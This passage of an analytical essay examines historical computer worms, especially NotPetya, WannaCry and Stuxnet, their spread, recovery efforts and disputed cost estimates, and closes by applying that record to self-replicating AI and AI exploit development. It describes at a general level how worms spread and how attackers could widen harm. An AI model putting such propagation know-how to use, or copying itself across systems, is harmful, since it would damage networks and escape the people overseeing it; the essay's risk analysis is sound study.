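If WannaCry had got into the company in the last row, it could have infected only the 50 unpatched computers, because it had no way to use passwords. NotPetya would almost certainly have reached the whole network, including nearly all of the 950 patched computers. The company could protect itself better against NotPetya by giving its technicians accounts that work on only a few machines, or by dividing its network so that computers in one part cannot log in to another.

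NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its creators did not intend to restore the files. The program kept no record of the keys needed to unlock them, and by 4 July it had collected only about $10,000, according to Minárik. It also damaged the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up. The damage hardly slowed its spread, because the worm waited at least ten minutes before restarting a computer and needed only minutes to cross a company's network.

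The number of machines NotPetya infected is uncertain. Microsoft detected the worm on more than 12,500 computers in Ukraine and on others in 64 more countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported the company's total as fewer than 20,000, with over 70 per cent in Ukraine. Yet the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 49,000 computers and servers. Microsoft probably counted only machines that sent it security data, and Maersk may have rebuilt some that the worm had not reached. The true total was probably well above 20,000 but could still have been far below WannaCry's.

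### Maersk

NotPetya entered the Danish shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk through a computer in Odessa that ran M.E.Doc, which the company used to file Ukrainian tax returns. In 2017 Maersk ran 76 ports and 800 vessels, with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Its computer staff had already warned about slow patching, outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. Some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Staff had planned and budgeted for a safer network, but executives never carried out the plan, which did not count towards the targets that set their pay.

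Within minutes, computers were failing in offices and ports around the world. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. Seventeen ports could not load or unload ships, some of which carried more than 15,000 containers. Lorries queued outside, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The ships could still sail, but nobody could easily find out where each container was supposed to go. Customers could not book new shipments until employees began taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

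Maersk set up a recovery centre in Britain, where up to 600 people from the company and the consultancy Deloitte worked at one time. They found backups of most individual servers, but could not find a copy of the directory, the record of which computers belonged to the network and who could use each system. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each held a copy, so that if one server failed, it could be restored from the others. This works when servers fail independently, but the domain controllers were all on the same network, and NotPetya had wiped every one the recovery team could find.

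After calling hundreds of colleagues around the world, the team found an undamaged domain controller in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected the office before the worm reached it. The connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee from Ghana carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. The team used this copy to begin restoring the network. Steinberg and colleagues do not estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

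Maersk staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, starting with the ports. The terminals took more than a week to get roughly back to normal, and full recovery took nearly two months. Maersk said its shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent during the outage because employees did the rest of the work by hand. It estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million, though some of its staff reportedly suspected this was too low.

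### What other companies lost, and who was responsible

*Pirates without Borders*, a 2020 study by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected the costs that eight listed companies reported.

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
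| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation software | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

These figures add up to about $1.8 billion, but the companies did not all count the same things. Merck's figure covers only 2017, while Steinberg and colleagues put its losses at $870 million, which may include later costs. Beiersdorf said 35 million euros of sales had moved into the next quarter, so part of its cost may have been sales that were delayed rather than lost. WPP's costs were small partly because it had never fully connected its computer systems. Although WPP had not planned this as a defence, it gave the company the kind of internal barriers that Maersk's staff had wanted.

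Besides costing companies revenue, NotPetya disrupted health care and safety monitoring. Merck could not supply certain vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and hospitals lost the Nuance service that transcribed doctors' dictated notes. At the Chernobyl nuclear site in Ukraine, the radiation monitoring system went offline.

Ukraine, the United States and Britain officially blamed Russia for NotPetya, and accounts of the attack attribute it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denied responsibility. It had annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the two countries' forces were still fighting in 2017.

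It is less clear whether the attackers meant to hit companies outside Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues argue that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business there, while Crosignani and colleagues describe the wider spread as inadvertent. Minárik notes that NotPetya was supposed to spread only inside organisations' own networks, probably to keep it on target, whereas WannaCry also scanned the internet at random. NotPetya also infected two Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom, which the attackers presumably did not want. The attack was therefore probably aimed at Ukraine and spread further than planned. But the attackers could have foreseen that risk, because they put the worm into a tax program that multinational companies had to use.

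### Losses passed on to customers

A company that relied on Maersk could lose money even if none of its own computers were infected. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure such losses. They used a database of commercial relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies in the table, then applied a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period.

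The study gives the example of two American medical equipment makers of similar size, one that ships its goods with Maersk and one that uses Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If the Maersk customer's profits fell after June 2017 while the other company's held steady, the study would attribute the difference to the attack. The actual comparison covered thousands of companies from 2014 to 2018, matched by industry, country and size. It is fair only if the two groups' profits would have moved similarly without the attack. They had done so before it, which supports that assumption.

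The customers' annual operating profit, as a share of total assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to similar companies, about a quarter of the sample's median. The damage was concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, whose profit fell by 2.9 points. Customers with five or more had no measurable loss, presumably because they could buy elsewhere. The researchers found no significant losses among the eight companies' own suppliers or among the customers' customers.

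Affected customers avoided cutting jobs or investment by using their cash reserves and borrowing more from banks, at higher interest rates. Within six months they had also formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar companies had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that NotPetya had hit.

The study estimates that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times what the eight companies lost themselves, and calls this conservative. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) kept the fourfold figure when they published the work in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The dollar amount is much less certain than the pattern of losses. The researchers estimated a loss of 1.3 per cent of the affected customers' assets, which totalled roughly $9 trillion according to the study's summary statistics. That would be nearly $120 billion,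 which is hard to believe, and most of it would fall on the largest companies, which an average across all sizes may describe poorly. Taking 1.3 per cent of the customers' profits instead gives $7.3 billion, so the published total seems to assume a far smaller effect than the one the researchers estimated.

That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The study also left out private companies, public bodies and firms in Ukraine, which would make the total too low. But if rivals picked up the sales that affected customers lost, the comparison would overstate the loss to the economy as a whole. The study gives good evidence that the harm spread well beyond the infected networks, but not that the multiple was four.

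### Why a second worm succeeded six weeks later

WannaCry had made the danger of the flaw widely known. Steinberg and colleagues write that millions of computers still lacked the necessary updates, but they give no source, and a reliable measurement of patching between the two outbreaks is hard to find.

The health service was slow to install the patch. By the evening of 14 May, two months after Microsoft issued it and two days into a national emergency, 44 per cent of general practices had installed it. Before the outbreak, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The health department did not know which trusts had acted on the alerts of March and April, and had no way to check until officials set one up on the day WannaCry struck. Organisations that WannaCry had missed were under less pressure to install the patch.

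Outdated software explains only part of the delay. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, but it issued a patch for it after the outbreak began, a step that Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called "highly unusual". However, only about 5 per cent of the NHS's computers and equipment still used XP. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, as did most of the computers that NotPetya infected, and the patch for Windows 7 had been available since March.

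People also had practical reasons to wait. Crosignani and colleagues note that many companies put off updates for fear of breaking other software. Hospitals could not always update scanners that ran Windows, because only the manufacturer could do so, and manufacturers often gave poor support. A failed update could cause problems immediately, whereas another worm might never come. The kill switch may have made delay easier to justify, since it ended the visible emergency without repairing any computers.

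NotPetya could have infected even a company that had responded well to WannaCry. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out, whether or not an organisation had installed the patch. But a firewall that let a company update its tax software would also have let in the infected M.E.Doc update. Even if the company had patched nearly every computer, NotPetya could still have spread using stolen passwords, as the calculation above shows. WannaCry gave companies an urgent reason to install one patch, but it did not expose the weaknesses in passwords and network design that NotPetya exploited.

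After its own losses, Maersk addressed those weaknesses by approving practically every security measure its staff asked for, moving its computers to Windows 10, and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

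## How much damage did worms do, and why was none a catastrophe?

NotPetya is usually estimated to have cost $10 billion, or roughly one dollar in every 8,000 of the about $81 trillion of goods and services the world produced in 2017. Insurers still count it as a catastrophe. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 catastrophic cyber events since 1998, not all of them worms, that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Insurance scholars have proposed a stricter test, which according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative is a loss of 0.2 to 2 per cent of a country's annual output. For the whole world in 2017, the lower end would be about $160 billion. No published estimate for any worm reaches 0.2 per cent of world output.

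### How good are the cost estimates?

Several of the largest totals come from mi2g, a London consultancy. In 2004 a contributor to *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, on the NANOG mailing list, repeated its figures and called the firm well known but "not necessarily well respected". Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, written for insurers, has a similar list of damage totals. Cyber Security Hub's *Global Cyber Attack* attributes the usual figure for WannaCry to Cyence, a company that models cyber risk.

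The table gives the best available figure for each outbreak, though several are poor. It includes Sobig and MyDoom, two e-mail worms with the highest published totals.

| Outbreak | Hosts infected | Cost estimate | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | $100,000 to $10 million | A Harvard researcher who surveyed users |
| Melissa, 1999 | More than 100,000 | $80 million | The FBI, method unclear; Verisk lists $1.2 billion |
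| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | More than 500,000 reported | $8.8 billion | mi2g, method unclear; Verisk lists $15 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | More than 359,000 | $2 billion | Verisk, from a list of past losses |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | $750 million | Verisk, from the same list |
| Sobig, 2003 | Uncertain | $37.1 billion | mi2g, method unclear |
| MyDoom, 2004 | Uncertain | $22.6 billion | mi2g, method unclear; Verisk lists $38 billion |
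| Conficker, 2008 | Several million | No sound total | Police put one fraud at $72 million |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 | $4 billion | Cyence, from a risk model |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Well above 20,000 | $10 billion | The White House, method unclear |

In February 2018 the White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). The White House did not give a damage figure at first. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Steinberg and colleagues cite, and a *Wired* article in August 2018 helped make it standard.

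In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer tried to trace the losses to particular victims. He attributed $1.7 billion to Merck, $1 billion to FedEx, $300 million to Maersk, up to $560 million to Ukraine, and $1.3 billion to a group of companies that included Mondelez. These add up to $4.9 billion, about half of the total. He assumed that the other known corporate victims had lost little, because large listed companies would have had to disclose serious losses. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that financial filings did not always give exact losses, and many private companies publish no accounts.

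Even the half of the total that has been traced is uncertain, because the figure for Merck, which comes from insurance data, is about twice the $870 million that Steinberg and colleagues report. A total of $10 billion is plausible, but the evidence is also consistent with half that amount, or with a larger total that includes losses by the victims' customers.

The damage estimates for earlier worms are even less reliable. Maersk rebuilt about 49,000 machines and put its losses at up to $300 million, or about $6,000 a machine, including lost business. At that rate, ILOVEYOU would have had to disable 1.4 million computers to match mi2g's estimate of $8.8 billion, and 2.5 million to match Verisk's estimate of $15 billion. It may have reached that many, but most of its victims still had working computers and had only lost some files and had to wait for their e-mail to be restored.

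The cost of lost working time is easy to overstate. If 10,000 employees who each cost $200 a day have no e-mail for a day, a consultant might record a loss of $2 million. But their employer loses much less if they do other work and answer their messages the next morning. The NANOG contributor similarly argued that companies already expect to rebuild Windows computers from time to time, so a worm adds less than the full cost of each rebuild.

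Repetition can make a weak figure look well established. Johansmeyer collected 93 published estimates for his 24 events, but ten events had only one estimate or several identical ones, and many of his sources were popular articles in list form. He also rejected the FBI's $80 million estimate for Melissa as an outlier, although that figure would have put Melissa far below his own threshold.

An earlier tally, in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, puts Sobig at $65.2 billion, adjusted for inflation. Mi2g's figure of $37.1 billion grows to almost exactly that amount after 19 years of 3 per cent inflation, the rate these tallies use. Sobig and MyDoom together make up 42 per cent of the tally's $310 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* uses the same total to argue that NotPetya was not the costliest attack, but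 that ranking is only as reliable as the figures for the two e-mail worms.

Early totals can also be far too low. A month after NotPetya, Cyence put the damage at $850 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017). Steinberg and colleagues' figure for Merck's losses alone is higher than that.

### Worms and natural disasters

Worms have cost far less than natural disasters, even if the estimates are badly wrong. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts the cost of all cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $350 billion after inflation, and that of natural disasters in 2024 alone at $635.8 billion. If the true cyber total were twice as high, more than 25 years of attacks would have cost about as much as that one year of natural disasters. Intelligent Insurer's *Big cyber attack could cost $53bn in economic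 losses, Lloyd's warns* puts the cost of Hurricane Sandy at $50 billion to $70 billion, at least five times NotPetya's. Even Verisk's $38 billion estimate for MyDoom is less than 0.1 per cent of world output in 2004.

A small share of world output can still be a serious loss for one country. Ukraine lost up to $560 million to NotPetya, about half a per cent of its annual output. That is within the range the insurance scholars proposed for a severe event, though Johansmeyer argues that the world absorbed NotPetya easily.

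### Attempts to price something worse

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers who had forecast very fast worms, estimated in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) that an extreme outbreak would do $52 billion to $103 billion in direct damage to the United States. They assumed that the worm would attack widely used Windows services and carry a highly destructive payload, and they described their estimates as approximations at best. If 50 million computers failed, a figure raised when network operators discussed the paper, the damage would be about $1,000 to $2,000 per computer. That is well below Maersk's $6,000 per computer, so the estimate may be too low for businesses that cannot work without their computers.

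CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) is a more detailed scenario by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and others. It describes a worm that combines the methods of ILOVEYOU and WannaCry. An employee opens an e-mail about a year-end bonus, and the worm encrypts the data on every computer sharing the network and forwards the e-mail to all their contacts. Within a day it has encrypted nearly 30 million devices, and it demands $700 for each computer. The imagined criminals avoid three weaknesses of WannaCry. Their worm has no kill switch, can track payments, and does not depend on a flaw that already has a patch.

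The researchers calculated losses for three versions of the attack.

| Devices the worm could infect | Companies infected, depending on size | Payload | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 1–9% | Encrypts data | $85 billion |
| 97.3% | 2–16% | Encrypts data | $159 billion |
| 97.3% | 3–21% | Encrypts data and wipes backups | $193 billion |

The last row may understate the harm. Its loss is only a fifth larger than the loss in the row above, although the worm infects more companies and also destroys their backups. Maersk's recovery relied on one surviving copy of its directory, which suggests that losing backups could be much more expensive. The calculations also leave out public institutions, and the researchers wrote that their extreme case was not an upper bound. Still, $193 billion was only about 0.2 per cent of world output in 2019, just enough to meet the stricter test of a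 catastrophe.

The Bashe and Weaver–Paxson estimates are of the same order of magnitude as Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion estimate for modified versions of the 2017 worms. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has observed an outbreak on that scale and the estimates depend on assumptions about how many computers would fail and what each failure would cost.

Losses could be much larger if an attack disabled a system that many businesses share. Lloyd's *Single cyber attack on Asia-Pac ports could cost $110bn* estimates that a virus that scrambles cargo records at Asian and Pacific ports could cost $110 billion, about half the cost of all natural disasters in 2018. Johansmeyer also discusses a 2015 scenario in which a blackout in the northeastern United States costs from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

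*Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) gives the highest estimate, for a hypothetical attack on a major payments system. The $3.5 trillion is the loss over five years, averaged across three levels of severity and weighted by probability. Lloyd's gave the mildest, at $2.2 trillion, a 3.3 per cent chance of happening within five years, and the worst, at $16 trillion, a 0.12 per cent chance. The chance of any of the three is about 4 per cent, so the expected loss is about 4 per cent of $3.5 trillion, or $140 billion.

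These losses would be large but would not halt the world economy. *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) equates a loss of $41.7 trillion with 6.4 per cent of world output over five years. By the same measure, the payments attack would cost about 0.5 per cent on average and 2.5 per cent at worst. Johansmeyer doubts such estimates because they rely so heavily on extrapolation from so little data. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, since its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance. The scenarios are more useful for showing which failures would be costly than for predicting how much they would cost.

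### Limits that came from computers and businesses

Most worms could infect only one kind of system, which kept some computers safe in every outbreak, but so many computers remained vulnerable that this can't explain why the damage was so small. CyRiM estimates that WannaCry infected about 0.1 per cent of the 400 million computers it might have reached. In the Bashe scenario, a worm confined to one operating system still costs $85 billion. Maersk's Windows computers failed together, and the existence of other systems elsewhere in the world did little to help the company.

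A better explanation is that people could usually repair the damage. Johansmeyer compares cyberattacks with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, some of them hard to reach. A worm leaves buildings and roads intact, and usually the computers too. Maersk's recovery team of up to 600 people rebuilt about eight machines per person per day. At that rate, it would take about 370,000 people to rebuild the 30 million devices in the Bashe scenario in ten days. That does not seem impossible, since most large companies employ their own technicians.

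Repair would be much slower if the machines needed replacing. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list (2004) agreed with Weaver and Paxson that suppliers did not have many spare computers, and compared the likely shortage to a supermarket emptied before a snowstorm. Reinstalling Windows also cannot restore a company's records if the worm has destroyed every copy. Recovery therefore limits the damage only for organisations that keep backups a worm cannot reach.

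People also kept essential work going without the infected computers. Hospital staff used pen and paper, and Maersk's employees took orders through personal e-mail. When intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) concludes that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have so far been less severe and easier to fix than people feared. Such workarounds depend on equipment that people can still operate by hand and on staff who know how, so automation could make them less effective.

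The victims of 2017 also had help from organisations that were still working, such as neighbouring hospitals and alternative suppliers. A worm that infected those organisations too would remove that help, so nobody can estimate its cost just by scaling up past losses.

### Limits that came from the authors

Most worms had mild payloads or none, as with the Morris worm, Slammer and Conficker. Their creators chose this, since a worm can both spread quickly and destroy data, as Witty and NotPetya did.

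Many later worm authors wanted money, which gave them a reason to keep victims' computers running or to make recovery possible. CyRiM puts WannaCry's ransom income at less than $150,000 and cites an estimate that the worm cost businesses $8 billion, twice Cyence's estimate. The criminals in the Bashe scenario earn between $1.14 billion and $2.78 billion, so money could also motivate a much larger attack.

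States may hold back for fear of hitting their own side, but NotPetya suggests that this fear will not always stop them. Johansmeyer put Russia's loss from the attack at about $245 million, a rough figure that depends on a proportion he admitted was arbitrary. He concluded that the loss was too small to change Russia's strategy. If he is right, the risk of damage at home would not deter a state that valued an attack highly enough.

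Defenders stopped some outbreaks, but often only because the worms' authors had left them time or an easy remedy, such as WannaCry's kill switch. Defenders had days to deal with the Morris worm, but only minutes with Slammer or, inside a company's network, NotPetya. Patching and disconnection therefore limit the harm from a slow worm much more reliably than from a fast one.

### Robust recovery or a lack of serious attempts

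Johansmeyer makes the strongest case for reassurance. He argues that businesses recovered from every outbreak, and that even NotPetya, which he considers the closest yet to a worst case for attacks that spread beyond their target, did little visible damage to the world economy. Recent events have also cost less. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the combined cost of the four latest events in its tally at $5.7 billion, less than half the average for a single event since 1998.

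It is well documented that organisations recovered from worms, but much less certain that the cost of worms fell. In the Loop's earlier tally, about 93 per cent of all losses came between 1998 and 2008. That period includes Sobig and MyDoom, whose estimated losses are probably too high, so some of the apparent fall is probably due to bad estimates. Maersk's recovery is better evidence that organisations can cope, though it also depended on a power cut in Ghana.

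The alarming explanation is that no one has tried to cause a catastrophe with a worm. No known worm has combined rapid worldwide spread with a payload designed to do as much lasting damage as possible. WannaCry spread worldwide but was built to collect ransoms, while NotPetya was destructive but apparently intended for networks with a connection to Ukraine. Eling argues in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that insurers and governments should act before a major failure sets off a chain reaction across the economy.

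The lack of a catastrophe among the 24 events is some evidence that one is unlikely, because people would have survived a worm that cost $200 billion and would have recorded it. But 24 events are too few to rule one out. If each event had the same independent chance p of becoming a catastrophe by the stricter test, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)^24, which is still about 5 per cent when p is 12 per cent. The record is therefore weak evidence against any value of p much below that. The calculation also applies only if future attackers have much the same aims and skills as past ones, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a capable attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

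## Did the worms' own capability set the limit on the harm?

The harm from a worm is the product of four numbers:

harm = N × s × p × L

The harm from a worm is N × s × p × L, where N is the number of hosts it can reach, s is the share of them that are vulnerable, p is the chance that a vulnerable host catches the worm before the outbreak ends, and L is the loss per infected host. If a worm can reach a million hosts, a tenth are vulnerable, half of those catch it and each infection costs $1,000, the harm is $50 million.

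The program influences all four numbers but does not determine any of them alone. A worm's author chooses the exploit, but software makers and administrators determine how many computers it works on. Faster scanning raises p, and a faster response by defenders lowers it. Even L depends on more than the payload, because encrypting a hospital's disk does far more harm than encrypting a disk that holds only games.

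### The product for two outbreaks

The table compares the Morris worm with WannaCry. Nobody measured s and p separately for either worm, so the table combines them as the share of reachable hosts that were infected.

| | Morris worm, 1988 | WannaCry, 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts within reach (N) | 60,000 | 400 million | 6,700 times as many |
| Share infected (s × p) | 5% | 0.05% | A hundredth |
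| Loss per infected host (L) | $330 | $5,000 | 15 times as much |
| Harm | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 times as much |

These figures are rough. The Morris column is based on an assumed 3,000 infections and a cost of $1 million, though published cost estimates range from $100,000 to $10 million. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti put the cost at about $1 billion, a quarter of Cyence's estimate. The loss per host is the total cost divided by the number of infections, so it is not independent evidence. Inflation accounts for a roughly twofold increase in L.

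Still, the differences are too large for these uncertainties to explain. WannaCry infected a much smaller share of the computers it could reach than the Morris worm did, partly because of the patch and the kill switch. It did far more harm because there were thousands of times as many computers, and people depended on them more.

Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts (p > 0.9), so a better program with the same exploit could have infected only about a tenth more. If twice as many people had been running the flawed database software, Slammer could have infected twice as many hosts without any change to its code.

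### Sophistication and harm

Overall, a worm's sophistication is a poor guide to the harm it does. ILOVEYOU used no new techniques, yet even cautious estimates of its cost reach $100 million. Conficker's controllers repeatedly improved it to stay ahead of defenders, but most of its copies did little damage. NotPetya was sophisticated and extremely costly, so skill can increase the harm.

This comparison is biased because people study the worms that spread. Many clumsy worms presumably failed within hours, without anyone estimating the damage. The record can therefore show that a simple worm can do great harm, but not how often this happens.

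Stuxnet, the most sophisticated of the worms, did little harm to most of the computers it infected. Its target was almost certainly the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), five to ten core developers may have needed six months to write it and a copy of the plant's control equipment to test it on. Stuxnet exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and its makers signed some of its files with certificates stolen from two companies. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) argued that they must also have tested it on working centrifuges containing uranium gas.

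The centrifuges normally turned at 63,000 revolutions a minute. About once a month, Stuxnet took over the controllers that set their speed. One attack raised it to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The next slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. An earlier version had raised the gas pressure instead, while feeding the plant's software readings recorded during normal operation.

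Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks and never tried random internet addresses. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. But contractors who worked at Natanz also worked elsewhere, and Langner believes they carried the worm to other clients on their laptops. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, more than Slammer's recorded total. About 60 per cent were in Iran, and the rest were spread over more than 150 countries. The payload did nothing on nearly all of these hosts, because it looked for one particular arrangement of industrial controllers and did not find it.

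The extent of Stuxnet's damage at Natanz is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain, and thought Stuxnet could be the cause. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that they later concluded Stuxnet had slowed the nuclear programme without stopping it. Langner cautioned that the plant's problems could have had other causes, since Iran had never run this type of centrifuge reliably.

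Langner also argued that Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed far more centrifuges but chose not to. Iran had thousands of spares, so he thought breaking every working centrifuge at once would have set its nuclear program back no more than the two years he attributed to Stuxnet. He estimated that well over half of the development cost went into disguising the damage as ordinary faults. Much of the worm's sophistication therefore kept the harm narrow and hard to explain.

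He warned that later attackers could give up that precision for scale. Power stations and chemical plants use standard controllers from a few suppliers, so a cruder attack on many sites at once might do more harm than a perfect attack on one. The blackouts that cyberattacks have caused since then were much smaller than he feared, but his reasoning follows from the product above. Stuxnet's makers put enormous effort into raising L at a single plant, and a less skilled attacker could try to raise N and s instead.

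### The skill behind a simple program

One could still argue that capability limited the harm, because the worms were simple but highly capable people were behind them. EternalBlue probably came from the NSA, and NotPetya reportedly came from Russian military intelligence. Before the program ran on each computer, people had to find the flaw, write the exploit and break into the company behind M.E.Doc. If "capability" includes all of that work, it was very high, and the harm may never have exceeded what it allowed.

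There is good evidence that this skill matters. Halstead and Righetti found broad agreement among experts and forecasters that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other tasks in making a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. They also asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but respondents clearly thought that a shortage of skill was one of the things limiting worms.

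Attackers can use exploits they lack the skill to write, as WannaCry's creators could after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Someone assessing them in March 2017 might correctly have concluded that they were unable to write such an exploit, but by May they no longer needed to. So even if the capability of the whole chain limits the harm, nobody can measure that capability by testing the program or its author.

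The Morris worm and ILOVEYOU are better counterexamples to the idea that a widespread outbreak always requires exceptional skill from someone involved, because each came from one student with no government agency behind him. Morris had some advantages as the son of the chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, but Spafford judged his code mediocre. De Guzman did not need to find a software flaw to spread ILOVEYOU.

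These worms are less informative about modern computers. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but Halstead and Righetti say that better security has since made this much harder. The security researcher Chris Rohlf gives some reasons in a blog post, *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024). Organisations install patches sooner, and a powerful exploit has become so valuable for spying or crime that few attackers want to waste it on a conspicuous worm.

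An attacker with modest skills can still look for undefended devices. Mirai needed only a list of default passwords, and Shai-Hulud spread with login tokens it found on developers' computers. Neither relied on an exploit like EternalBlue. So the objection that worms depended on borrowed skill is strongest for well-maintained computers and weak for cheap cameras and TV boxes.

### Shared software as the multiplier

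An exploit is worth more to an attacker when more computers run the software it targets. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance had therefore become a danger to society. They cited a figure of 94 per cent for Windows' share of the American consumer market. The association that published the report had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, so it had reasons besides security to want the company's power reduced. Geer lost his job at a security company after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

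Geer and colleagues mainly argued that a spare computer protects a business if the first one fails by chance, but not if a worm can infect both, as Maersk later found with the copies of its directory. They therefore wanted businesses to use different kinds of system, as farmers grow more than one crop. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry, and wrote that this rule "would moot monoculture risk."

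That was too optimistic. The scanning worm in the earlier example had a reproduction number of 25, so halving the share of vulnerable hosts would not stop it. Slammer's infections would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. To stop the worm in the example through variety alone, people would have to divide their computers equally among at least 26 systems that share no flaws. The 50 per cent rule would still have prevented a worm with a single exploit from infecting more than half of the computers.

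ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) called the comparison with crops "rubbish" and said analogies let people avoid thinking about the actual subject. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, still considered monocultures dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he now thought the argument had serious flaws.

One objection to the idea that a single exploit can infect everyone was that computers with the same operating system are less alike than cloned potatoes, because they have different settings, patches and firewalls. Schneier pointed out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, which is at most 1 per cent. The objection is fair, but ten million infected computers is still a very large outbreak.

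He also thought the report had played down the cost of diversity. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs experts in both. Some of their knowledge overlaps, so the cost does not double, but the company loses the savings from doing everything one way. It may also become less secure, because one system that experts configure well is safer than two that less expert staff configure badly. And two systems would add little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato grown in South America.

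Schneier's last objection was that a mixed network gives attackers more ways in. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance each year of being hit by a worm that disables every computer running it. A company with one system has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its computers. If it splits them equally between two systems whose failures are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of losing half and a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of disabled computers is the same in both cases, so diversity is worth paying for only if losing all of them is more than twice as bad as losing half. That is probably true of a hospital that could move its patients to wards where the computers still work.

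Microsoft later introduced a kind of variety that still left administrators with only one system to learn. According to eWeek, the company announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would load parts of its programs at different places in memory on each computer. An exploit that relied on a known location would then usually fail. Rohlf lists this technique, along with a less uniform internet, among the reasons why internet-wide worms declined. The technique does not stop a worm that logs in with a stolen password, as NotPetya did.

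### Applying the record to AI

Hurst (2025) applies the history of worms to AI in *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems*, arguing that even simple autonomous code can cause widespread disruption. His examples are the Morris worm, Stuxnet and a software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. The Morris worm supports his argument, but Stuxnet was neither simple nor widely disruptive.

Rohlf draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers worms the closest precedent for AI that copies itself, and thinks the defences that made worms rare would also obstruct AI. He added in October 2024 that no existing model had the hacking ability such an AI would need. That claim is now out of date, since Halstead and Righetti report that models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026, but his argument about defences does not depend on it.

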